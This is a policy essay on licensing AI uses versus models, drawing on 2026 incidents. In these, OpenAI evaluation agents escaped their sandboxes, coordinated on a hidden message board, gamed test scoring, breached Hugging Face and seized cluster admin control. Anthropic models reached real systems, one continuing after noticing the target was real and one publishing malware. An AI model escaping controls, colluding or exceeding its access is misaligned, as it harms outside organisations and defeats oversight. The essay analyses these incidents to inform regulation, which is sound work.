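Agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release.

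Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble with its agents. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note for other agents, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. A team at the company noticed such messages in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Evaluations resumed, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again.

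Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, so most took no part. Agents most often joined to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. The investigators rarely saw agents try to deceive people.

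Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, and the only account of those is OpenAI's own, which is fairly damaging to the company. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of over 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

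No customer was involved, so an ordinary deployment license would not have applied. Even a license for use by staff might not have covered the intrusion, which happened while the research model was being tested rather than used for work.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. That same week, agents running Sol without the public safeguards were inside Hugging Face's systems. The government's approval of the public version did not cover those agents.

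### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by the time of publication, and neither had noticed anything.

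The tests were exercises in breaking into fictional companies. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have, though they kept their safety training.

The three models involved behaved differently:

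- Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's data. It recognized that the system was real and continued anyway.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

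Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. If so, that is mildly encouraging for a regulator, because checking whether a test machine has an internet connection is much easier than checking what a model will do with one.

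Checking a sample of the records would not have been enough. Six runs in 141,006 is one in about 23,500. The chance that a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have seen at least one of the six is:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%

The monthly sample that suits the hospital would be nearly useless here. An internal-use license would have to require automatic review of every run.

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 already had customers, so some of their uses might have been licensed, but those licenses would have described systems with filters. Under Howard's broader definition, which includes connecting a model to outside systems to test it, these runs were deployments. But Anthropic thought the models were not connected, so it would not have applied for a license, which shows why a rule triggered by connection is weakest when the developer connects a model by mistake.

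### What an internal-use license would state

Supporters of licensing uses can reply that the definition of deployment is too narrow, and that the model itself still needs no restriction. The law could treat the developer as a deployer, which would have to describe its own use of a model and get permission, as a hospital would. The wording would not be a great obstacle, since Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

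Suppose a developer wants an agent to write and run experiments for its next model. The terms below combine recommendations from Stix and colleagues with rules that OpenAI adopted after July. Terms that neither source covers are plausible guesses.

| Term of the license | Research agent inside the developer |
|---|---|
| Model | One named model and its variants, until their tools, computing power or test results change by more than a stated amount |
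| Users | A list of research staff, with wider access only for those who need it |
| Task | Writing and running experiments; a person approves any change to the next model's training |
| Tools and data | A separate copy of the code and a fixed budget of computing power; no internet access, and no way to alter its own monitoring |
| Tests before use | Scheming and attempts to get around restrictions, on tasks as long as the real ones |
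| Monitoring | Automatic review of every session from start to finish, including the model's reasoning |
| Oversight | A board inside the company approves changes; the regulator receives a report on the system before work starts |
| Grounds for suspension | Unauthorized access or communication, gaps in monitoring, or a serious alert that staff cannot explain within 30 minutes |

This is a real license for a declared use, and it would have been worth having for OpenAI's long-running model, but it is much harder to justify than the hospital's. A wrong dose in a discharge summary harms one patient, while an error that the research agent introduced into training code might reach every customer of the next model months later, when it would be hard to trace. Mateusz's questions about effects outside the domain have no reassuring answer when the system's job is to help build another system.

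The developer would also have reason to press for looser terms. Stix and colleagues observe that wider permissions make an agent more useful and give its owner a competitive advantage, and that agents may soon write code faster than people can review it. An AI company might therefore gain a great deal from removing the requirement for human approval, while a hospital gains little from giving its drafting system internet access.

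### When the license would begin

Kwon and Casper argue that internal use may have no clear starting point. Researchers try a model on a few tasks, give it another tool and come to rely on it, so its deployment has no single date. Which of the 2026 incidents a license covered would have depended on the starting point chosen.

| The license begins when | OpenAI's long-running model | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's tests | Main difficulty |
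|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer first gets access | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Ignores internal use |
| Staff rely on the model for real work | Covered, except during evaluations | Not covered | Not covered | Reliance grows gradually |
| The model first runs with tools, even in training or tests | Covered | Covered | Covered | Such runs are a routine part of development |
| Training begins | Covered | Covered | Covered | Nobody yet knows what the model can do |

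Only the last two starting points cover everything, and both would require a license before the model had a use in the ordinary sense.

Training is hard to license because it keeps changing the model. The hospital's license names one version, but a model in training has a new version after every update. Kwon and Casper note that even after the main training ends, a company may keep adjusting an internal model and split it into variants for different jobs. They imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then gets small changes every day in February. By March its abilities may differ substantially, although no single change seemed worth reporting. A license could limit tools and computing power without naming a version, as in the table above, but the regulator would then be approving models that nobody had tested.

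Evaluation is also hard to license, because a developer would have to say what the model will do before testing what it can do. Developers often remove safeguards for these tests, since testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. If each test needed its own permission, developers would probably run fewer tests, and everyone would know less about the models.

A regulator could instead license the place where tests happen. Once it had approved the isolation, the monitoring and the procedure for stopping a run, the developer could test whatever it liked inside. Governments already do something similar for research on dangerous germs, requiring laboratories to meet set standards even though nobody knows how an experiment will turn out. Both companies' accounts suggest that such standards would have helped. OpenAI had suitable monitors but did not use them, and Anthropic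 says that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

But a license for a test facility is no longer a license for a declared use. Like a duty to guard the weights, it need not limit what the model can do, but it applies whatever the model is for and starts before anyone has chosen a use. Regulators could therefore no longer wait for applicants to describe their uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, which suggests that the facility's requirements would have to become stricter too. Someone would then have to judge each model's capabilities before testing had finished.

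### What existing law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, already deals with internal use, though by disclosure and not by permission. As Kwon and Casper explain, it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public reports it requires depend on outside release. Separate provisions cover internal use by large developers. These companies must:

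- publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- review those assessments before they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company;
- send the state a confidential summary of the assessments every quarter;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and say whether internal use was involved.

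SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to address safety risks when they report concerns. The law does not define "extensively", so a company can largely decide when the duty to review begins. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently verify them. Quarterly reports are also slow relative to the pace of these systems. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on July 8, and the company detected suspicious activity on July 19.

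New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as SB 53 and leaves the same word undefined. Its ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, but it lacks SB 53's protection for employees. Its most useful addition is a register of large developers, which must file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York and renew it every two years. The state will know which companies to watch, but Kwon and Casper point out that it will not learn from the register which models those companies run internally.

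A shorter deadline helps only after a company has recognized an incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after making the connection, sooner than either state's ordinary deadline, but two months after the messages that might have warned it.

The European Union's AI Act reaches further on paper. It covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, and exempts only those built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models would not qualify for the exemption. The Act covers general-purpose models less directly, because the relevant duties refer to placing a model on the market. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction says a model should count as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal systems would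 probably meet that description, though key boundaries remain untested.

The Union's code of practice sets out how developers that sign it can meet these duties. They should assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including when the model gets new tools or more computing power. An internal-use license would need something close to this, which is better than reassessing on a fixed schedule. But the developer still decides whether a change is large enough to matter, and it must send the regulator a detailed report only when it places a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's procedures, along with reports of serious incidents.

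The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, and would forbid developers that refused from deploying their models. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that refused and used its model only internally. Officials would also have to know that the model existed before they could ask for it.

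None of these measures requires a company to get approval before using its own model. But they would have done more about the 2026 incidents than a licensing law limited to customers, which would have imposed no requirements in those cases.

### Tests before a model helps build its successor

Some proposals would regulate only the internal use that worries people most. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses a requirement that a developer evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. This resembles a deployment license for a single high-stakes task, and the company could still use the model freely for email or accounting.

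Lorica, who says he is cautious about new regulation, finds the idea practical in principle, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. It is also unclear what the task would include. In discussing a separate proposal to pause AI systems that improve themselves, he asks whether a coding agent would count if it improves a training pipeline, or if it runs experiments and picks the best results. If such agents count, a company like Anthropic would need the test for nearly every new model from the day its engineers started using it, and if they don't, the rule might apply to hardly anything. The tests would also have to last as long as the real work, since shorter tests of OpenAI's long-running model had not revealed the problem.

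Another proposal would require developers to offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. The aim is presumably to let outsiders find its faults first and to stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves. Lorica objects that public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools. The Hugging Face intrusion supports his objection. Customers used GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that greatly reduce such behavior, so OpenAI would have learned little from their experience about the version in its test environment. The rule could also push a company to release a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos Preview.

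It remains to decide who should judge the tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that development can be subject to limits that outsiders verify and audit. According to Lorica, Anthropic has begun to give METR's researchers access similar to an employee's.

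Examiners of this kind would not need the developer to tell them when a deployment had begun. The investigation at OpenAI started after the damage, lasted six days and covered only questions the company had agreed to. An examiner with permanent access might have seen the agents' messages in May. But OpenAI's staff saw some of those messages, so the examiner would also have needed the authority to stop the run and enough understanding of the messages to use that authority.

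## Whether a regulator could write and enforce licenses by use

An agency that licensed uses would have to deal with every hospital, bank and software firm that wanted to run a model for a high-stakes task, while examiners placed inside AI companies would have only a handful of workplaces to watch. Governments already approve medical devices and driverless cars for particular uses, and their record is the best available guide to how well such an agency would work.

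### Medical devices and their intended use

In the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends partly on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration's briefing *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that intended use depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. The agency can infer that intent from the firm's statements, the product's design and the way the firm distributes it, so a firm can't be sure of avoiding device regulation by leaving the word "medical" off the label. The riskier the device, the more evidence the agency wants before the firm may sell it.

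By this test, a general-purpose model is usually not a device, because its developer does not intend it for medical use. A product that another firm builds on the model may be one. The agency kept to this position in an August 2026 discussion paper, writing that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Under the approach it is considering, reviewers would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (RAPS's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Framework for Regulating GenAI Devices*). This is probably the closest American practice comes to licensing uses and leaving models alone. But the paper changes no policy, and its web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open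 whether existing law would allow the paper's ideas.

The FDA has little experience with language models so far. It has authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, but MedTech Dive reports that most do not use generative AI. The most likely exception is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) notes that the company itself claims the app is the first cleared software with a patient-facing language model, and the public record is unclear. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app does not mention a language model, and MedTech Dive wrote after the August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

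The language model's role in the app may explain the confusion. A doctor sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the maximum dose and the rules for changing it. The patient reports meals, symptoms and blood sugar by voice or text. According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The agency cleared the app without a clinical trial, based on software documentation and usability studies, because the app was similar enough to an insulin calculator already on sale. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the main risk in such a design is now that the model will pass the wrong facts to the calculator, rather than invent a dose.

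A regulator can approve a narrow product with a general model inside it, at least when the model doesn't make the important decision. The hospital in the running example could use this design. Ordinary software could copy the medicines and doses straight from the patient's record, and the model would write only the account of the illness and treatment. That would remove much of the danger of a wrong dose, although the record might be out of date.

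However, the hospital might not need the agency's permission. American law excludes software intended solely for a health facility's administrative support from the definition of a device, and the 2024 briefing gives clinical documentation as an example of an administrative function. But the briefing also explains that a system that summarizes a doctor's conversation with a patient may make up a diagnosis that nobody raised, and diagnosis is a device function. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes the August paper for not settling which functions count as devices. So even in the easiest case for deployment licensing, the agency best prepared to handle it may lack jurisdiction.

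### Off-label use

Approving a product for one purpose does not stop people from using it for another. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, but American doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing. They have much the same freedom with devices. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and found little or no scientific support for 73% of that use.

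These figures are old, and off-label treatment is sometimes the best available, especially for children, whom drug trials often leave out. But the figures give some idea of how much trained professionals can depart from approved uses, even when they keep records and can lose the right to practice. If a fifth of the requests to the hospital's system fell outside its license, 1,200 of its 6,000 monthly drafts would be violations. Nobody could investigate that many one by one, so either the filter would have to block most of them or the regulator would have to widen the license.

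A deployment license could be stricter than drug approval, which mainly binds the manufacturer. The license would also bind the hospital, and the system's log would record each departure from the declared use. But tests for one use are less relevant to other uses for an AI system than for a drug. A drug is the same substance whatever the doctor prescribes it for, so its toxicity tests remain partly relevant. If a doctor used the drafting system to interpret an X-ray report or write a legal letter, the pharmacists' count of wrong doses would be no help in judging the result.

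### Driverless cars and their operational design domain

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. An applicant for a deployment permit must describe this domain and certify that its cars are designed not to be able to drive themselves outside it.

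This is nearly the bounded-operation requirement on a smaller scale, and companies can meet it. In 2021 the department gave Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, a permit to deploy its cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and in nothing worse than light rain and light fog. A car can measure all of these conditions and stop if one of them changes.

The permit did not prevent a serious failure inside the domain it covered. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but still allowed tests with a driver. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety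 information about the technology. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators.

The suspension took about three weeks, which is fairly quick for a government office, and it stopped one company's risky activity without stopping its research or its competitors' cars. The Commerce Department failed to do roughly the same with Fable 5, partly because there were no published criteria. But the state depended on the company for an honest account of what the car had done, and an AI regulator that relied on an operator's logs would have the same weakness.

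Unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, a user can switch a general model to a different kind of work, such as from medicine to law, by typing a sentence, if the model's filters allow it. No instrument detects whether a conversation is still about discharge summaries as reliably as a satellite receiver detects whether a car is still in San Francisco. A possible substitute is one of the ten tests proposed in the FDA's paper. According to Innolitics, it would check whether a product stays within its scope when users try to trick it, pressure it emotionally or lead it astray over a long conversation. A product that refused too many proper requests would also fail. This is a sensible test for the hospital's system because the system's scope is clear.

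### A declared use with almost no limits

OpenAI could apply for a license to run ChatGPT as a "general assistant" for the public. If the regulator refused because nobody can set bounds on such a use, it would ban the most popular AI products. If it granted the license, nearly every use would be permitted, so requiring a license would accomplish very little.

The FDA's approach shows how a general product can avoid review under rules based on use. The agency's proposed risk scale ranks advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high, even when it is only information. UpDoc needed clearance to give such instructions under a doctor's plan. But a patient can ask for the same advice from a public chat service that the agency has never reviewed, because its developer does not sell it for any particular medical purpose. According to the 2024 briefing, products are difficult to classify when their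 uses are very broad or hard to constrain.

A licensing law that was strict with narrow products but placed no effective requirements on general ones would create a bad incentive. If the hospital needs a license for a careful, narrow system but its doctors can open a general assistant on their phones without one, some doctors will use the phone, where no pharmacist reviews the drafts and no filter checks the medicines. The law would also push developers toward general models, while Yoshua Bengio hoped that regulation would push them toward specialized ones.

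A regulator could exempt general assistants but require a license from any organization that uses a model for a listed high-stakes task. A hospital would then need a license whether it bought a specialized drafting system or told its doctors to use ChatGPT, and it would have to forbid unlicensed use on the wards. This would cover most professional use, but not people acting outside an organization, such as a patient asking about insulin at home or a criminal working alone.

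A regulator could also define the assistant's license by exclusions, allowing the operator to offer anything except, for example, help with weapons, individual dosing instructions and control of industrial equipment. Such a license would impose real limits, but they would apply to every customer and every purpose, and the operator could comply only by training the model to refuse or by applying the same filters for everyone. In practice, the license would be a general safety rule for the developer's main product, which is what many supporters of model-level rules want.

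A third possibility is to regulate how the operator manages risk. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules about design or performance. They think a performance test suits a narrow function such as AI-assisted braking in a car, but is harder to apply to a foundation model with many uses. They would require firms to maintain systems for managing their own risks, with people overseeing the technology throughout. This is more realistic than asking OpenAI to list what people will do with ChatGPT. But the license would then depend on the quality of the company's management and hardly at all on the use, so the result would resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's supervision of companies.

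The first solution keeps licensing tied to uses but leaves the largest products mostly outside it. The last two shift the burden from the use to the developer. I can see no version that fully covers a general assistant without placing some of that burden on its developer.

### The hospital and the coding agent

A coding agent writes, changes and runs software, which can serve any purpose, and it can act in far more ways than a chat service. It still sounds narrower than a general assistant because it is associated with a particular task and profession. The table compares it with the hospital's system.

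| Item | Discharge summaries | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Ward doctors with staff accounts | Programmers, and automated jobs that start the agent with nobody present |
| Task | One kind of document | Any kind of program |
| Tools | Two read-only searches | A command line, which can do nearly whatever the user's account can |
| Data | Records on the doctor's ward | The company's code, and any passwords or customer records stored near it |
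| Test before approval | Count the wrong doses in a sample of drafts | Set sample projects, which may not resemble the next real one |
| Human check | A doctor reads a page or two and signs | A programmer approves thousands of lines, or looks only at whether the program works |
| Sign of unlicensed use | A request that has nothing to do with a departing patient | Hard to define, since almost any program is within the task |
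| Worst likely accident | One patient gets the wrong medicine | A flaw reaches everyone who uses the software |
| Effect of suspension | Doctors write their own summaries | Work may stop on many products at once |

A regulator could improve several entries in the right-hand column. It could borrow terms from the license sketched for a developer's own research agent, such as a separate copy of the code and no internet access. It could also require that live passwords be kept out of the agent's reach and that a person approve any irreversible action in advance. Such a license would resemble Cruise's permit because it would restrict where the agent operates, not the purpose of its work. These conditions are also easy to inspect. The FDA is considering similar issues in medicine. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)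 reports that the agency has asked whether systems that take many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review need additional evaluation.

The limits would protect least against harm from the finished program, which leaves the restricted environment when the company sells it or puts it into service. Unlike a driverless car, which does its damage on the road where it has permission to drive, the agent might make a mistake that causes damage a year later in a customer's warehouse. A separate copy of the code also would not stop a dishonest programmer from asking for malicious software and taking it away.

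It would be more useful to base licenses on where the software will be used. If a power company wanted an agent to alter the programs that control its network, it would declare that use, which has a recognizable worst case, and an electricity regulator could require independent testing before any change went live. An agent that built a restaurant's website would need no license. The coding agent itself would remain unlicensed as a product, much as the general assistant does under the first solution, but the regulator would focus on the uses where a bad program could do the most harm.

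### How many licenses

The number of applications would depend on whether every hospital had to apply or a vendor could get one approval for a product that many hospitals use. Suppose that about 6,000 American hospitals each want five licensed uses, or 30,000 in all, and that one reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Work in the first year | Every hospital applies | Vendors apply for 100 products |
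|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 30,000 reviews of 40 hours: 750 reviewers | 100 reviews of 400 hours: 25 reviewers |
| Four model updates | 120,000 reviews of 10 hours: 750 reviewers | 400 reviews of 100 hours: 25 reviewers |
| Audits of 2% of hospital uses | 600 audits of 40 hours: 15 reviewers | 600 audits of 40 hours: 15 reviewers |
| Total | 1,515 reviewers | 65 reviewers |

Most of the initial reviews would happen only once, so after the first year the totals for hospitals alone would fall to about 765 and 40. A government would be unwise to build the first version, particularly because 200 reviewers examining the same drafting product at 200 hospitals would mostly repeat one another's work.

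Approving products, which is close to what the FDA does, has the drawback that the reviewer sees the vendor's instructions but not how each hospital uses the product. One hospital might give accounts to temporary staff or stop reading the samples, and the regulator would find out only if that hospital was among the 2% it audited. The sensible compromise is for the vendor to get the product approved once and for each hospital to register its users, name someone responsible and accept inspections. Small hospitals could manage the paperwork this requires.

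### Updates and changes of use

FDA took 85 days to review UpDoc, an app with an established predecessor. The agency received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared it on December 23, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6. If every new model needed a review as long as UpDoc's, a hospital's license might always name an outdated model.

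American device law offers a partial answer in the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. UpDoc's plan allows for changes such as new insulin products, other languages and new ways of entering data. Every change must leave the dosing logic fixed and deterministic, and readings imported from another device must exactly match what the patient would have typed. Under the FDA's clearance letter, a change within the plan needs no new application, but the agency's rules require one for a major change in intended use. A deployment license could draw the same distinction. Translating the summaries into Spanish might be a planned change, while entering prescriptions would be a new use. Europe's AI Act similarly makes a hospital that changes a system's purpose answerable as its provider.

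Replacing the language model is a harder change to plan for, because no one can inspect the difference between two sets of weights as one might inspect a revised formula. The vendor would have to repeat the tests, and rare errors need large tests. Suppose that the old model makes a dangerous dosing error in one draft per thousand and the new model makes twice as many. A test of 500 drafts would find no errors at all with probability

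0.999^500 ≈ 61% for the old model, and 0.998^500 ≈ 37% for the new one.

The worse model would therefore get a perfect score more than a third of the time. With 5,000 drafts, the vendor could expect about five errors from the old model and ten from the new one, a visible difference but not a certain one. Having ordinary software copy the doses would be cheaper than testing on this scale.

The developer may also change the model without the vendor's consent. In 2024 the FDA had not yet authorized any "unlocked" AI device, one whose model keeps learning during use. The agency also recognized that a vendor may have little control over a model it rents. One question in the August paper is which contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect such changes. At a minimum, a license should require the developer to give notice of a change and keep the approved version running while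 the vendor tests the next one.

The regulator would have to rely on monitoring to catch changes that nobody announces. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, such as regular retesting and clinicians' review of sampled outputs. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that this will come easily, because the agency has raised the idea for other devices before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to act on it. She also notes that quality rules require new checks when a maker changes the design, but a generative system's performance may drift with no distinct change to trigger them.

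Licensed systems can also become dangerous in combination. Suppose the hospital has licenses for the drafting system, which can only display text, and for a pharmacy system that prepares orders from signed documents. If a programmer connects the two, a drafting error can lead to a wrong drug order after a single signature, even though each system still complies with its own license. A hospital with 20 licensed systems has 190 possible pairs, too many to assess in advance. A workable rule would treat any automatic connection between two licensed systems as a new use that the hospital must report. The regulator could then ignore the pairs that nobody connects.

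### Who answers for the harm

When the hospital's system produces a wrong dose that reaches a patient, the doctor, the hospital, the vendor and the model's developer may all have contributed. According to the FDA's policy on purchased software, a device maker that builds on somebody else's software generally gives up control over how that software develops but "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. This gives the patient one company to hold responsible, and gives that company a reason to choose its supplier carefully.

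The rule is less fair when the maker cannot see inside what it buys. The 2024 briefing acknowledges that a device maker may find it hard to learn how a developer trained a foundation model or on what data. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, suggest identifying the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For the hospital, that would divide responsibility roughly as follows:

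- the developer, if it changed the model without notice or concealed a known fault;
- the vendor, if it skipped the tests or left a filter off;
- the hospital, if it gave accounts to the wrong people, connected systems without reporting it or ignored the log;
- the doctor, if a careful reading would have caught the error.

A doctor who signs 30 accurate drafts from an AI system will read the next one less closely, and a vendor that sells the system as a way to save time is counting on that. If the law blamed the doctor whenever there was a signature, nobody else would have much reason to make the drafts accurate.

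A legislature would also have to decide whether a license protects its holder from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval for medical devices blocks many claims under state law, but it had earlier declined to give the same protection to devices cleared for their similarity to older ones. Protection would encourage companies to apply for licenses. It might be reasonable after a thorough review, but would serve patients poorly if the regulator had spent only 40 hours reviewing the application.

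Liability rules can indirectly regulate models. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a fraud statute that makes model developers jointly liable for what users do. Developers could respond only by changing how they build their systems, even though the statute reads like a rule about conduct. A licensing law meant to leave models alone would therefore have to limit developers' liability to their own faults, such as updating a model without notice.

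### Whether existing regulators could share the work

A single agency that knew enough to judge hospitals, banks and power stations would be very large and hard to staff. Health, financial and energy regulators already know their industries and inspect many of the likely applicants. With some added technical staff, they could handle the declared uses in their own fields. Financial regulators could adapt the FDA's risk scale for banks. Risk on that scale rises with how independently the software acts and how bad a wrong answer would be. But Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each position on the scale would require, or how the positions correspond to its existing device classes.

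Sector regulators would handle the shared model badly if each examined it alone. A master file like the one the FDA's paper proposes would help. In it, the developer would confidentially describe the model's architecture, training data, known failures and plans for notifying customers of updates. With the developer's permission, anyone applying to sell a product built on that model could refer to the file. The file would not authorize the model for any use, and each applicant would still have to prove its own product safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). If bank and energy regulators could consult the same file, a developer would have to answer the common questions only once.

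The file would be voluntary, and according to Innolitics the agency recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A government could make disclosure compulsory. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models that would record details including computing power, training data, test results and security measures. Developers would check their entries twice a year and could group related models into families to save work. The proposal deliberately leaves out licensing and safety standards. The government would enforce registration mainly by requiring customers to verify that a model was registered before using it, and would fine developers as a second resort.

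A register would fit well with deployment licenses because a hospital can check one in a minute. But a compulsory register is itself a model-level rule, though a light one. Licensing by sector works much better with a register, so there are administrative reasons to regulate the model to some extent, even in a scheme based on use.

Dividing licenses by sector also leaves gaps, because coding agents, general assistants and phishing operations don't belong to any particular industry. Some office would have to handle the uses that no sector regulator covers, and those would probably include the hardest ones.

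### What state legislatures already regulate

American states have shown that legislatures can write many rules about AI uses. Roughly three-quarters of state AI bills concern downstream uses, according to the survey by the International Center for Law & Economics. The 2025 bills counted in the University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) include 223 on the public sector, 113 on consumer protection, 91 on transparency and labeling, 72 on child safety, and 64 on biometrics and deepfakes.

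Most bills fail, so bill counts overstate how much law there is. The Institute for Family Studies' *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* cites a count of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, of which 136 became law and only 26 directly regulated AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025*, which tracked a narrower set of bills that would affect industry, found that about 9% passed. Some rules on models have passed too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more ambitious state proposals for frontier developers failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

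The most common laws on AI use forbid a specific act. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all states prohibit intimate deepfakes made without consent, and that over half ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked even some of these simple rules, finding the election laws of Hawaii and California too broad. But nobody has to apply for permission under such laws, and the state needs staff only when someone complains.

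The state record is therefore better evidence for use-based regulation than for licensing. A ban on fake intimate images works without an inspector because the victim knows what has happened. But a patient who takes the wrong dose for a month may never learn that a model wrote it down. Paying for 65 reviewers would be worthwhile for harms like this, which are serious and hard for the victim to detect.
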